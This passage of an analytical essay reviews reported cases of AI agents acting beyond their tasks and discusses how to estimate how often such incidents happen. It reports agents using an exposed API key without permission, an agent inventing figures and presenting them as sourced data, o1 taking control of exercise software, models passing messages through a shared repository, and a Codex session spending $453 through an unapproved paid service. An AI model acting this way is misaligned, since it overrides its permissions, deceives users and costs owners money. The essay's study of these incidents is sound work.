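### Smaller cases

OpenAI described an earlier case in its 2024 system card for the o1 models, which covers their abilities and risks. In a security exercise, a preliminary version of o1 had to break into a practice program and retrieve hidden text, but a fault in the test setup had kept the program from starting. The model looked around the network, found that it could control the software that ran the exercise, and used it to start a new copy of the program in a way that revealed the text.

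OpenAI considered this harmless and roughly what we would expect from ordinary troubleshooting. It also noted a resemblance to instrumental convergence, since the model had responded to an impossible task by gathering more resources. The resource was access, and as in the wallet case, the model needed it. But the exercise had asked the model to break into something, so it is weaker evidence of what a model does when its job doesn't involve breaking in.

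IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked a model a routine question about earnings in a California county. The model found an exposed API key, a kind of password that lets a program use an online service, and used it without permission. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made some up and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for. In another case, models in separate training runs used an internal software repository as a message board while searching for missing input files, which they never recovered.

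Except for ROME, the models in these cases all lacked something their task seemed to need, such as a working target, a set of figures or a file. Many other break-ins are harder to classify. Engadget lists the AI platform Hugging Face, Australia's Medicare portal and several US federal agencies among the victims of AI agents, but we can't tell from a list of victims whether the agents broke in to get a resource for their task.

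### One theft out of how many runs?

The wallet case proves that a model of this kind can take tokens without permission. A factory owner would also like to know how often it happens. Let $x$ be the number of published cases, $n$ the number of runs in which an agent lacked something and could have taken it, and $d$ the share of cases that the developer both notices and publishes. A rough estimate of the rate is

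$$\frac{x}{d\,n}.$$

For wallets, $x$ is 1, because only one theft has been published. If there were 50 such runs and OpenAI caught and published every theft, the rate would be 2 percent. If there were 100,000 runs and only one theft in ten was published, the rate would be 0.01 percent. The relevant number of runs is also smaller than the total, because a model with a full wallet has no reason to look for another.

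Uneventful runs would be just as informative, if developers counted them. Suppose an agent runs short of wire 300 times at a plant and never takes any without permission. If it took wire with probability $p$ each time, the chance of such a clean record would be

$$(1-p)^{300},$$

which falls to about 5 percent when $p$ is 1 percent. The owner could then be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 percent, at least for shortages like those 300. Neither the ROME team's account of the mining nor the press coverage of the wallet includes a count of this kind.

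On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports on cases from the previous six months. The company said these were individual instances and did not show how often its models misbehave, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The six reports also did not cover every case it knew about, according to IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour as models hide mistakes*. OpenAI says it prefers to disclose cases that reveal something new. That policy is reasonable for researchers who want to learn about new problems, but it makes the reports a poor sample, since another theft of test tokens might be left out if similar thefts had already been reported.

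The number of reports can also rise when behaviour hasn't changed. The wallet theft happened in June, and OpenAI found it in September because it had begun to look more widely. A plot of cases by discovery date would show an increase that came from better monitoring.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has collected 44 incidents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involve both deception and going beyond the task. The collection is the nearest thing to a general survey, but we can infer little from the total because of how METR gathered the incidents. Eighteen come from its own evaluations, where it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept those that looked most interesting on a quick review. Another 24 come from public documents, and companies shared the last two anonymously.

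Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from documents by Anthropic and three from a post by OpenAI. The difference may only reflect how much each company publishes, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's models misbehave more often. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. It found that no agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased its records, so routine monitoring could have caught every one of them. This is only somewhat reassuring, because an agent that did erase its records would be less likely to appear in such a collection.

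### How narrow these agents were

ROME and the OpenAI model each had one job at a time, but both were general-purpose models that could write and run programs. ROME's developers had also trained it in a simulated online shop, where it searched for products and placed orders.

We can't tell from these reports what a scheduler trained only on schedules, or an industrial controller limited to a few settings, would do if it were able to look for money. The cases are far more relevant to a plant that uses a general-purpose model with internet access to do its scheduling.

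An unverified story from OpenAI's user forum comes closest to that situation. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user describes telling several sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to keep working until they finished their assigned batches. According to the post, one session reached its subscription's usage limit and wrote a program that continued the work through a separate service that charges by use, which cost $453 in one day.

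The agent used the extra computing power for its task, and bought it with the owner's money instead of taking it from a stranger. The writer had given the agent a list of prohibitions but hadn't thought to forbid the paid service. Another company's coding agent had always asked before spending anything, and the writer had assumed this one would too.
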